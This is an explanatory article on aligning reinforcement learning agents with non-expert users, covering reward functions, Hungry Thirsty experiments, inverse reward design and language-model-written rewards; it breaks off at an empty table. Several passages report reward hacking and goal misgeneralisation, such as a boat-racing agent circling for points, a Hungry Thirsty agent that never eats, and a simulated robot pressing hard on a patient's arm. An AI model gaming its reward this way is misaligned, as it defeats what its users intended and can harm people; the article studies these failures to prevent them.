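# Aligning a reinforcement learning agent with a non-expert user's reasoning and values

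## What it means for an agent to share a person's reasoning and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that determines the reward. A non-expert user can judge or describe behaviour but has no training in reinforcement learning. Aligning an agent with that user means getting it to act as they would want, for the reasons they would give. The problem comes up with household robots, self-driving cars and software that carries out tasks on a computer. Research on it draws on machine learning, robotics and the study of how people use computers, and takes its idea of a reason from philosophy.

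### The learning loop

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, which for a robot may be camera images or the angles of its joints, and takes an action. The situation changes, and a number comes back: the reward. Researchers call the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation its *policy*, and the rule that gives each step its number the *reward function*. A recorded sequence of situations and actions is a *trajectory*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a course of behaviour, usually with later rewards counted for less:

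return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one is multiplied by about 0.35. Because the agent is trained to increase the sum rather than any single reward, it can learn to accept a poor reward now for better ones later, as when it takes the long way round an obstacle. The reward is also the only way anybody's wishes reach the agent in this loop, so training does nothing to protect what the reward leaves out.

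### A robot arm and a cup of coffee

One task recurs in this literature: a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate it with a seven-jointed arm and add four objects that have no bearing on the task (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). Four *features* do have a bearing on it, a feature being a measurable aspect of behaviour on which a reward may depend. They are the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The reward for a situation s is then a weighted sum,

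R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ is a feature and each w a weight that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. Adding up R(s) along a trajectory gives the trajectory's total. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the same form for an arm that brings a mug down from a cabinet while a person sits nearby. In their account only the person knows the weights. They differ from one user to the next, and even from day to day.

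Features need exact definitions before a computer can use them. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) defines the laptop feature as 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between gripper and laptop, or zero if that distance is more than 0.3 metres. The cup feature is zero when the gripper points straight up and grows as the gripper tips.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent loses 1 point at every step. It also loses 0.1 points per step for each centimetre the gripper intrudes into a 30-centimetre zone around the laptop, and 0.3 points for the same intrusion on the person, because this user minds crowding a person three times as much as crowding the laptop. Assume that the cup stays upright and later rewards are not discounted.

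| Route | Steps | Laptop intrusion (cm, summed over steps) | Person intrusion (cm, summed over steps) | Total with the user's weights | Total with the two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 14 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Over the laptop | 10 | 80 | 0 | −18 | −34 |
| Close past the person | 10 | 0 | 80 | −34 | −18 |

The detour scores best under the user's weights. If the laptop penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the route over the laptop would score best, at −11.6, even with the same features and routes.

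### Three aims

Sharing a person's reasoning and values can require up to three things of an agent. First, its policy should do what the user asked. If the agent is carrying a cup, for example, the cup should arrive full, without wetting the laptop or making anyone duck. Second, the policy should depend on the considerations the user would cite, so moving the laptop or the person should change the agent's path, but moving the apple should not. Third, the policy should weigh those considerations as the user would when they conflict.

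An agent can share a person's considerations but weigh them differently. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) makes a similar distinction formally, deriving a person's preferences from a set of motivating reasons and a weighing relation. Motivating reasons are propositions, such as "coffee is available there", that can affect how the person ranks the options they are true of. The weighing relation ranks combinations of these reasons. The person prefers option x to option y exactly when the weighing relation ranks the motivating reasons true of x above those true of y. A preference can therefore change because a new reason starts to motivate the person, even if the weighing relation stays the same, and two people motivated by the same reasons can still disagree because they weigh them differently.

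In the cup example, features correspond roughly to reasons, and weights to the weighing relation. The match is imperfect because a weighted sum fixes each feature's influence regardless of the other features, while a weighing relation doesn't have to. For example, a user might tolerate a slightly tilted cup anywhere except over the laptop. Separate weights on tilt and closeness to the laptop can't express that preference, so someone has to add a feature that combines the two.

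Values are broader than features. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) adopts a definition of values as what people consider important in life. Care for other people's belongings is a value in this sense, and it explains why the laptop matters. However, an agent that matches someone's values may still behave badly. Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that motivate a person from those that should, and give the example of a reckless driver who is unmoved by the danger. An agent that perfectly reproduced this driver's considerations and their weights would also drive recklessly.

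### Policies that agree until the laptop moves

Suppose the laptop stood on the left half of the table in every lesson. One policy keeps its distance from the laptop, and another keeps to the right half of the table wherever the laptop is. Both carry the cup around on the right every time, so the lessons can't distinguish them. If somebody then moves the laptop to the right, the first policy carries the coffee around on the left, while the second carries it over the keyboard. A user who had to explain the original detour would have mentioned the laptop, not the right half of the table.

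*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar case. A robot carrying coffee encounters the laptop in a new position, and a person pushes the robot's arm farther from it. The person knows that distance to the laptop matters wherever the laptop is, but the robot's reward does not yet reflect this. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, attribute many failures in robot learning to such mismatches. These include features that correlate with the right behaviour during training but are irrelevant to the task, and that mislead the robot when conditions change.

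Policies that respond to the same considerations, here the laptop and the person, can also trade them off differently. In the table above, both sets of weights choose the wide detour when there is room for it. If a box blocks the detour, the policy with the user's weights makes the user's trade-off and moves the cup over the laptop, while the policy with the swapped weights moves it close past the person.

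*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues the wrong objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies it with "distinguishing" levels, in which the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour, and "non-distinguishing" levels, in which they call for the same behaviour. In its environments Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, every training method produced policies that scored well on the non-distinguishing levels. On the distinguishing levels, low scores on the true goal coincided with high scores on the substitute, which training had never used, so the low-scoring policies were still competent but pursued the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained makes such outcomes predictable. It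 tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines on over 250 unfamiliar environments each.

The ambiguity remains even when the teaching is flawless. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data. Similarly, more lessons with the laptop on the left would fit both cup policies equally well, but a single lesson with the laptop on the right would distinguish them.

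### No need to think like a person

An agent can match a user's reasoning in this sense even if its internal computation does not resemble human thought. A policy depends on the laptop if moving the laptop changes what the arm does, and one can test this directly. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, also relied on behaviour alone. They reasoned that morally motivated help should persist even as the helper has to give up more, and they measured how sensitive an agent's helping was to this increase. Agents whose reward function gave weight to others were less sensitive than agents with more self-interested rewards. The researchers had chosen those rewards themselves, so the test recovered a difference they already knew about, in one family of agents. It is less certain how well the test would work on an agent whose reward nobody had specified.

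Whether two systems have similar internal representations of the world is a separate question, and it is measured separately. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers take measurements from each system, infer its internal representation, and compute a single score for how similar the two representations are.

The robot still needs some internal way to represent what the user cares about. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person teaches from their own representation of what matters, while the robot interprets the teaching through its own features. If the person cares about how close the robot comes to them, for example, and none of its features corresponds to that distance, the robot may learn the wrong reward however carefully the person teaches. Their measure of fit is high when a simple linear transformation of the robot's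 features recovers the person's. It subtracts a penalty for each extra dimension, because surplus features make accidental correlations more likely. The measure does not restrict how the robot computes its features.

### What a non-expert can supply

A person without training can usually judge behaviour, give or pick out examples, and put a reason into words. Blair and colleagues built a system around these abilities. It shows the user an agent's behaviour and asks for one to three sentences on whether the behaviour fits a value such as respect. They required that the system be usable by people who don't know how to program or design a good reward function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), people find interactive feedback much easier to provide than demonstrations, and they don't need to be near-optimal at the task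 themselves. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do.

Non-experts can't write reward code, and engineers who write it often get it wrong. Listing every feature in advance is hardly more realistic, since Bobu and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify everything that may matter to a person. Teaching one feature at a time may be feasible. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* tests this with people new to its method, who teach a robot the laptop feature by starting its gripper above the laptop and moving it away.

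Someone also has to choose the training settings. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot partly on human choices between pairs of trajectories. They had to set the size of the neural network (256 hidden units), the learning rate (0.0002) and a multiplier (0.1 or 0.2 in their comparisons) that controls how much the learned human reward counts relative to the task's own reward. A user can tell which of two drives looks safer, but few could say whether the multiplier should be 0.1 or 0.2.

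The feedback users give is incomplete. A choice between two trajectories shows which one the person prefers but not why. The reason could be clearance from obstacles, as Nayak and colleagues observe, or smoothness, or a balance of speed and safety. Users also have limited attention. Merker and colleagues describe a user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee while paying little attention to how close it comes to the person. The user may even still be forming the preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

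### The agent alignment problem

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, stated the general problem in the form used here: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They call this the agent alignment problem and consider one agent with one user. They do not address whose preferences should count, how to combine the preferences of several people, or when an agent ought to disobey.

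Leike and colleagues propose reward modelling, in which the system learns a reward function, called the *reward model*, from the user's feedback on the agent's behaviour, so an engineer doesn't have to write one. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn a high return from this model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. In the cup example, the "what" includes keeping the cup upright and clear of the laptop while carrying it, and the "how" is the sequence of joint movements. The reward model and the policy are trained at the same time, so the user keeps judging the behaviour as it changes.

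The division means that the user does not have to react to every movement of the arm or work out which earlier movement led to a spill. It also makes faults easier to locate. Spilled coffee may result from a reward model that gives too little weight to keeping the cup upright, or from a policy that has not yet learned to control the arm.

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, but argue that if the user also asks for an explanation, evaluating it is typically easier than producing it. The assumption seems safe for the cup, because anyone can see coffee passing over a keyboard. The second assumption, that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, is more doubtful. A reward model could reproduce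 every judgement the user has given and still depend on the right half of the table. Leike and colleagues define a solution purely by behaviour, and the agent's reasoning would matter little if its behaviour matched the user's intentions in every possible situation. But a user sees only a small sample of situations, and in the rest the agent's behaviour depends on the considerations and weights it has learned. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that success is not guaranteed.

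The work begins by defining the goal and explaining why a reward written by hand tends to miss part of it. The user then needs a way to guide the agent, such as describing the goal in words, giving praise or advice while the agent acts, taking the controls, demonstrating the task or choosing between trajectories. Each form of guidance needs an algorithm that turns what the person does into something the agent can learn from. The same guidance can fit several sets of reasons, so the next step is to draw out the reasons behind a judgement and then the values behind those reasons, which the user may first have to clarify in conversation. An agent trained on a person's judgements may also learn to win approval for behaviour the person would reject on a closer look. The last step is to test the agent in situations where a policy that shares the user's considerations, and the weight the user gives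 each one, would act differently from a policy that has only matched the user's past choices.

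## Why handwritten rewards miss what people want

To write a reward by hand, a person must assign a number to every kind of situation the agent may meet. People tend to choose each number by how good the situation looks at that moment, although the agent will maximise the sum of the numbers over time. They also omit what they take for granted. Few people who send a robot for coffee would think to add that it shouldn't shove anyone aside on the way. And they adjust the numbers until the agent behaves well in the cases they try, so it may still behave badly in others. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that specialists work this way too. Of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

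### The Hungry Thirsty grid

To see how such rewards go wrong, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a small square grid with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst sets in with probability 0.1 at each step and lasts until the agent drinks at the water. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few as possible of the 200 steps in an episode.

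The reward consists of four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, in that order. The goal translates directly into [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent 1 point for every step without hunger. To maximise its total points, the agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty again, and walks back to the water.

Now take an invented alternative, [−1, 0.9, 1, 1]. It looks sensible. Being hungry and thirsty at once is the worst state, being hungry alone is slightly worse than having eaten, and no state without hunger scores below a state with it. It even passes the filter that Booth and colleagues used to discard hopeless candidates, which removed a reward only if "hungry only" paid at least as much as each of the two states without hunger. Suppose that food and water are six steps apart. One round of the intended behaviour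 then comes to this:

| Part of the round | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from the water to the food | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 on average | 1 | 10 |
| Walk back thirsty | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole round | 23 | | 10.3 |

That is about 0.45 points a step. An agent that stays at the water and never eats is thirsty on roughly one step in ten, so it earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71 points a step. Training on this reward therefore favours an agent that goes hungry for the whole episode.

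The calculation ignores discounting and the end of the episode, and it assumes that thirst returns only while the agent is eating. This last assumption makes the figure for the intended behaviour too high. In the real grid, the agent may become thirsty on the way to the food and have to turn back, and counting those wasted trips lowers the figure to about 0.3.

The four states are in a reasonable order, but the gaps between their rewards and the time the agent spends in each state create a problem that can't be seen by looking at one state at a time. Ten steps of eating earn only 1 point more than ten steps of being hungry without thirst. Six steps of walking back thirsty earn 11.4 points less than six steps of being hungry without thirst.

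The right gap also depends on the map. With 0.4 in place of 0.9, by the same calculation, the round trip scores higher than staying at the water when food and water are three steps apart (0.51 against 0.26), but lower when they are nine steps apart (0.17 against 0.26). Both distances occur in the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used.

### Thirty experts

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents but could train as many as time allowed. They received $40, and $10 more if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid. Food and water moved to new corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward had to work for every placement.

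Booth and colleagues then computed the best possible policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor γ, and counted how many steps the agent spent without hunger. This kept bad luck in training from affecting the result. When food and water were on adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to behaviour as good as the goal itself would produce, but only 14 did when they were on opposite corners. The other 16 rewards, or 53%, failed to encode the task.

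Eleven of those 16 had a reward that worked in the easier placements, which fits the idea that people tune rewards to the placements they happen to see. Food and water can be placed on different corners in 12 ways, four of which use opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing an opposite-corner placement.

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest a cause. Of the 30, 83% ranked the states aloud by how good they were, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that some states would come up more often than others. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and being both was worst. This led to the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], for which the best policy is to drink forever. Booth and colleagues consider this habit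 of rating states separately the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base that on reading the transcripts, and didn't test whether teaching people to think about totals would fix it.

A reward may also describe the task correctly and still train an agent badly, because learning algorithms differ in what they can learn from. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They called a participant's final choice overfitted if one of that person's earlier attempts gave at least 20,000 more hunger-free steps with at least one algorithm, out of the million steps in 5,000 training episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier placements, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 hunger-free steps with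 one algorithm, and then settled on [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the results each time. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A user who wrote a reward without knowing what a discount factor is couldn't tell whether the reward or that setting had caused an agent's disappointing behavior.

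### Would untrained users do worse?

The study used "expert" loosely. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, and seven of the 30 experts were undergraduates. All of them knew that an agent maximises its total reward, or return, but most wrote reward functions as if it didn't. People who have never heard of a return would probably fare no better. This is an inference, though Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found that non-experts also focus on the present moment when giving an agent feedback.

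Few studies have tested novices directly. In 2025, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* reported no earlier approach that let non-technical people specify a reinforcement learning problem for a robot, and tested two with 409 online participants. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared rewards with goals, which describe the state the agent should reach. Participants strongly preferred goals, but the researchers were surprised to find that non-experts specified and interpreted rewards just as well. Having to use numbers may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems. Still, participants could have been equally good at both and made frequent mistakes with each.

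People can also choose very different reward weights for the same task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned a reward for a simulated lunar lander and ended up with widely different weights for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings.

### What designers leave out, and what they add

Hungry Thirsty has one goal that everybody knows, but driving has no measure that simple. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effect on everyone outside the car. A designer has to think of all of these, find a way to measure each, and combine them into one number.

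Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the designers used *reward shaping*, which means adding extra reward for behaviour they expected to lead to good driving, to speed up learning. Some rewards favoured staying near the centre of the lane, others overtaking, others not changing lanes. Such rules of thumb easily fail. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Designers are drawn to shaping outside driving too. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), a study with 51 participants, found that shaping seemed the most natural way to speed up learning for most designers, expert or not. In Hungry Thirsty, 97% of participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain goal. Some forms of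 shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but they require the designer to keep the true reward separate from the extra reward.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a finished reward. One tests whether the reward ranks two trajectories in the order people agree on. Another calculates how much risk the reward would lead an agent to accept. In an invented example, arriving earns 10 points, crashing loses 10 and staying parked earns 0. An agent trained on this reward would set off whenever the chance of a crash was below 50%, because the trip would then have a higher expected reward than staying parked. The first three checks cover shaping, agreement with human rankings, and risk. Most of the published rewards failed the tests in these checks, and on some tests all of them failed. A passenger could carry out the ranking check without any training.

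*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent earns high reward through behaviour that the person who set the reward did not want. In a well-known case, an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle in place collecting them instead of finishing the race. Scoring points and winning had seemed to go together until an agent tried to maximise points. The agent that sits at the water in Hungry Thirsty is another example, and in both cases the learning algorithm worked as it should.

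### Reading the written reward as evidence

One response is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a literal objective, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence about any others. The method infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write this one, then plans cautiously across all of them.

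The inference needs the written weights, a model of the environment for which the designer wrote them, and a range of possible true weights w. The system first works out how the robot would behave in the design environment if it followed the written weights, and records the average total of each feature along the way. Call these totals φ̃. It then assumes that a designer is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour by the true standard:

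P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w·φ̃ is the true reward of the behaviour that the written weights produce, and β expresses how competent the designer is. At β = 0 the written reward carries no information, and at high β the designer hardly ever makes a mistake. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives a probability for each candidate:

P(w | written weights) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

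P(w) is the probability of w before the designer writes a reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that a candidate doesn't seem more probable just because it rates every behaviour highly. Computing Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible written reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation samples a limited set of rewards. Another treats the written reward as though the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, and infers the weights from those imaginary demonstrations.

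Finally, the robot samples a set of plausible reward weights and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward. It usually calculates the worst case separately at each step, using the weights that give the lowest reward there.

Suppose, for example, that the designer of the coffee-carrying robot arm tested it only at an empty table and wrote a reward that subtracts 1 point per step, with no penalty for crowding a person. At an empty table, penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 points per centimetre of intrusion all produce the same behaviour, so the inference does not change their relative likelihoods. Now somebody sits down, and the arm can take the short route close past them or the wide detour, the two routes compared in the earlier table. Under the reward as written, the short route scores better, at −10 against −14. Under the harshest plausible penalty, the short route scores −34,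 so the cautious arm takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world whose designer plans for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to set its weight. In another, meant to imitate the boat race, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain on the design map but differed on lava, which one of them registered as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. The same was true when the robots had no lava feature, only 50 raw sensor values per cell. In the hardest version, those values passed through a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. Both robots did worse there. The literal robot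 did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had to draw its inferences from terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to work out which weights were uncertain.

The researchers drew all of these rewards at random or fixed them in advance, rather than having people write them. The method also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

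The method's weakest point is its assumption that the written reward works in the situations for which the designer wrote it, apart from random slips. Eleven of the Hungry Thirsty participants fit this assumption fairly well, since their rewards worked on adjacent corners and failed elsewhere. But five participants wrote rewards that failed even on adjacent corners. Under the reward [−1, 0.9, 1, 1], staying at the water is better than the round trip at every distance the grid allows, so the inference would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to stay there. Caution can't fix this error, because the evidence itself is misleading. Booth and colleagues suggest that the inference should account for designers' habit of rating single states, so that the system could correct for it.

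### A separate reward for each situation

The same inference can make rewards easier to write. A designer tuning one set of weights for many situations often fixes the robot's behaviour in one situation and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each situation, and these rewards need not agree. The system treats each one as evidence about a common true reward and multiplies the probabilities, so a candidate stays plausible only if it accounts for the behaviour in every situation. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible weights.

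Of these methods, the one from Ratner and colleagues comes closest to having been tested with lay people. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and did not ask for any technical background. Thirty workers used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm, weighting its distances to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. After moving the sliders, they could watch what the arm would do. Every worker did the task twice, once setting a separate reward for each situation and once setting a single reward for all of them.

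People took 51.4% less time on average to write separate rewards than a single one. Behaviour planned from the separate rewards also had 69.8% less *regret* in new situations. Regret is how much less true reward a behaviour earns than the best possible behaviour. In the grid worlds, the average ease-of-use rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Part of the gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work, so Ratner and colleagues applied the inference to the single rewards as well. That helped, but separate rewards still did better.

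The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the grid world's five terrains. When every map contained all five, people had to balance them all at once with either method, and the methods did about equally well. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

These results show that untrained people can set weights under very favourable conditions. Someone else had chosen the features, and the screen showed the path the robot was supposed to take, so the workers only had to find numbers that reproduced it. A user at home has to decide what the path should be, and may not notice that a feature is missing.

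### Finding the case where the reward fails

A designer who had seen a person at the table would have added a penalty for crowding them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, therefore have the system look for situations that the designer ought to see. It works in rounds:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the situations considered so far.
2. The system infers a range of plausible true rewards, using the formula from inverse reward design.
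3. It draws a batch of possible new situations from a simulator and estimates, for each, how much a reward written for that situation would narrow the range.
4. It shows the designer the most informative situation, together with the behaviour that the current reward produces there.
5. The designer revises the reward, and the next round begins.

A situation is informative when the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in it. For the penalty on crowding, an informative situation is one where somebody is sitting at the table. The system tends to find failures without needing a definition of failure, because the current reward is often wrong in such situations.

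He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The reward had six features, including speed, distance to other cars and progress towards the lane. They compared their method of choosing situations with choosing at random and with choosing the most crowded roads, a common idea of a hard test. With simulated designers, their method led to better driving on new roads than either alternative. The crowded roads were repetitive, and earlier revisions of the reward had often dealt with them already. One revealing situation was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

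They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised rewards over four rounds. The researchers scored the results with seven tests for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the method's situations produced the fewest faults on new roads. Some of the cases that the experts rated as worst, such as near-collisions, passed all seven tests, so a list of forbidden outcomes would have missed them.

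A non-expert could spot the near miss in the simulation, but correcting the weights afterwards takes training, and all 14 participants were experts. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, aim to spare non-experts that step with a guided process that turns their objectives into measurable terms and sets the weights from their preferences between trajectories. The search for situations also needs a simulator that can produce the awkward case, such as a person at the table.

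### Reward design in 2026

Much of the recent work keeps the cycle of writing, training and revising but has a language model write the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots, with the same amount of training for each, and tests 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback before the next revision. Many ideas that researchers had expected to help made little difference. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that giving a language model an extremely detailed description of the goal often produced no better-aligned reward than giving it none.

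A system that revises rewards automatically also needs a standard for judging the result, and in these benchmarks the standard is usually a reward that people wrote. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. The correlation between their ratings of success and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on a set of simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Two raters are very few, but the humanoid failures were clear. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

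The researchers then wrote two movement routines by hand to check whether odd training runs were to blame. A humanoid that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward as the trained policies, which showed that the reward itself was at fault.

In another simulation, a robot had to scratch a patient's itching arm. It scored well on the benchmark's main reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That reward left out the patient's comfort. The benchmark has a separate reward for what the patient would prefer, and the robot scored badly on it.

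## Describing the wanted behaviour in words

A person who can't write a reward function can still describe the behaviour they want, and a large language model can turn the description into a reward. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text, including some of what people usually mean by words like "stubborn" or "trot". *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the methods into those where the model supplies the reward itself, based on what the agent did, and those where it writes a program that calculates the reward.

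### Judging the behaviour directly

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3, an early large language model, as the reward function. Before training, the user describes the goal or gives a few examples of good and bad behaviour. After each episode, the system assembles a prompt from four parts: a description of the task, the user's text, a description of what the agent just did, and a question about whether this behaviour fits what the user wants. The model answers yes or no, and a small program converts the answer to 1 or 0, which the learning algorithm uses as the reward.

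The hardest of their tests was a bargaining game in which an agent called Alice divides books, hats and balls with a partner. Alice had to bargain in a particular style. One style was stubbornness, which the researchers defined as making the same proposal repeatedly. They gave the language model three example negotiations, each with a short explanation, but not the definition. It labelled 90% of negotiations correctly, averaged over four styles. A conventional classifier given the same three examples labelled 50% correctly, and needed hundreds more examples to match the language model. Agents trained on the language model's labels bargained in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true definition.

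Much of the labels' accuracy came from the explanations. In a simpler game, the agent had to accept or reject an offered share of some money, as a particular user would. One example with an explanation was enough for accurate labels. Without the explanation, accuracy dropped by about 32% on average, because a single rejected offer doesn't show whether the user minded the percentage or the amount. Some later methods collect a reason with every comparison the user makes.

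Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten users, who chose a bargaining style or named one of their own, such as "polite". Each user picked three negotiations from a list of ten, said whether Alice had shown the style, and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with yes and no swapped. Users then rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56. The users' words clearly affected the agent, but an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

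The method needs a description of the agent's behaviour in words, which is simple for a negotiation and awkward for a robot arm. Vision-language models don't need this description because they process images as well as text. In *Intent‑Based Reward Inference for Value‑Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, such a model compares the agent's behaviour with a goal stated in ordinary language, and the reward is based on that comparison. On standard simulated tasks, the agent did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in rewards. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe two earlier variants. VLM-RMs bases the reward on how well an image matches the text of the goal, while RL-VLM-F learns a reward model from preferences between images.

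### Writing, testing and revising code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the reward as a computer program and improve it over several rounds:

1. The system gives the language model a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that list what a reward can measure, such as the position of each fingertip.
2. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions, since some of them won't run.
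3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate that does run.
4. A *fitness function*, which measures success at the task, scores every policy.
5. The system takes the best candidate and summarises how each part of its reward changed during training.
6. The model reads the summary and writes 16 revised versions. It may change a weight, replace a formula or add a new part.

A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, or up to 400 training runs. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. When the model received only the fitness scores, without the summary in step 5, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

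Step 4 is the difficult one for a non-expert. Here too, the benchmark's designers had written the standard of success. A user who wants coffee carried carefully has no such standard, and writing one would be most of the job.

Other systems from this period include Text2Reward, which generates reward code that gives the agent feedback throughout the task rather than only at the end, and REvolve, which evolves reward programs using human feedback.

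| | The model judges behaviour | The model writes reward code |
|---|---|---|
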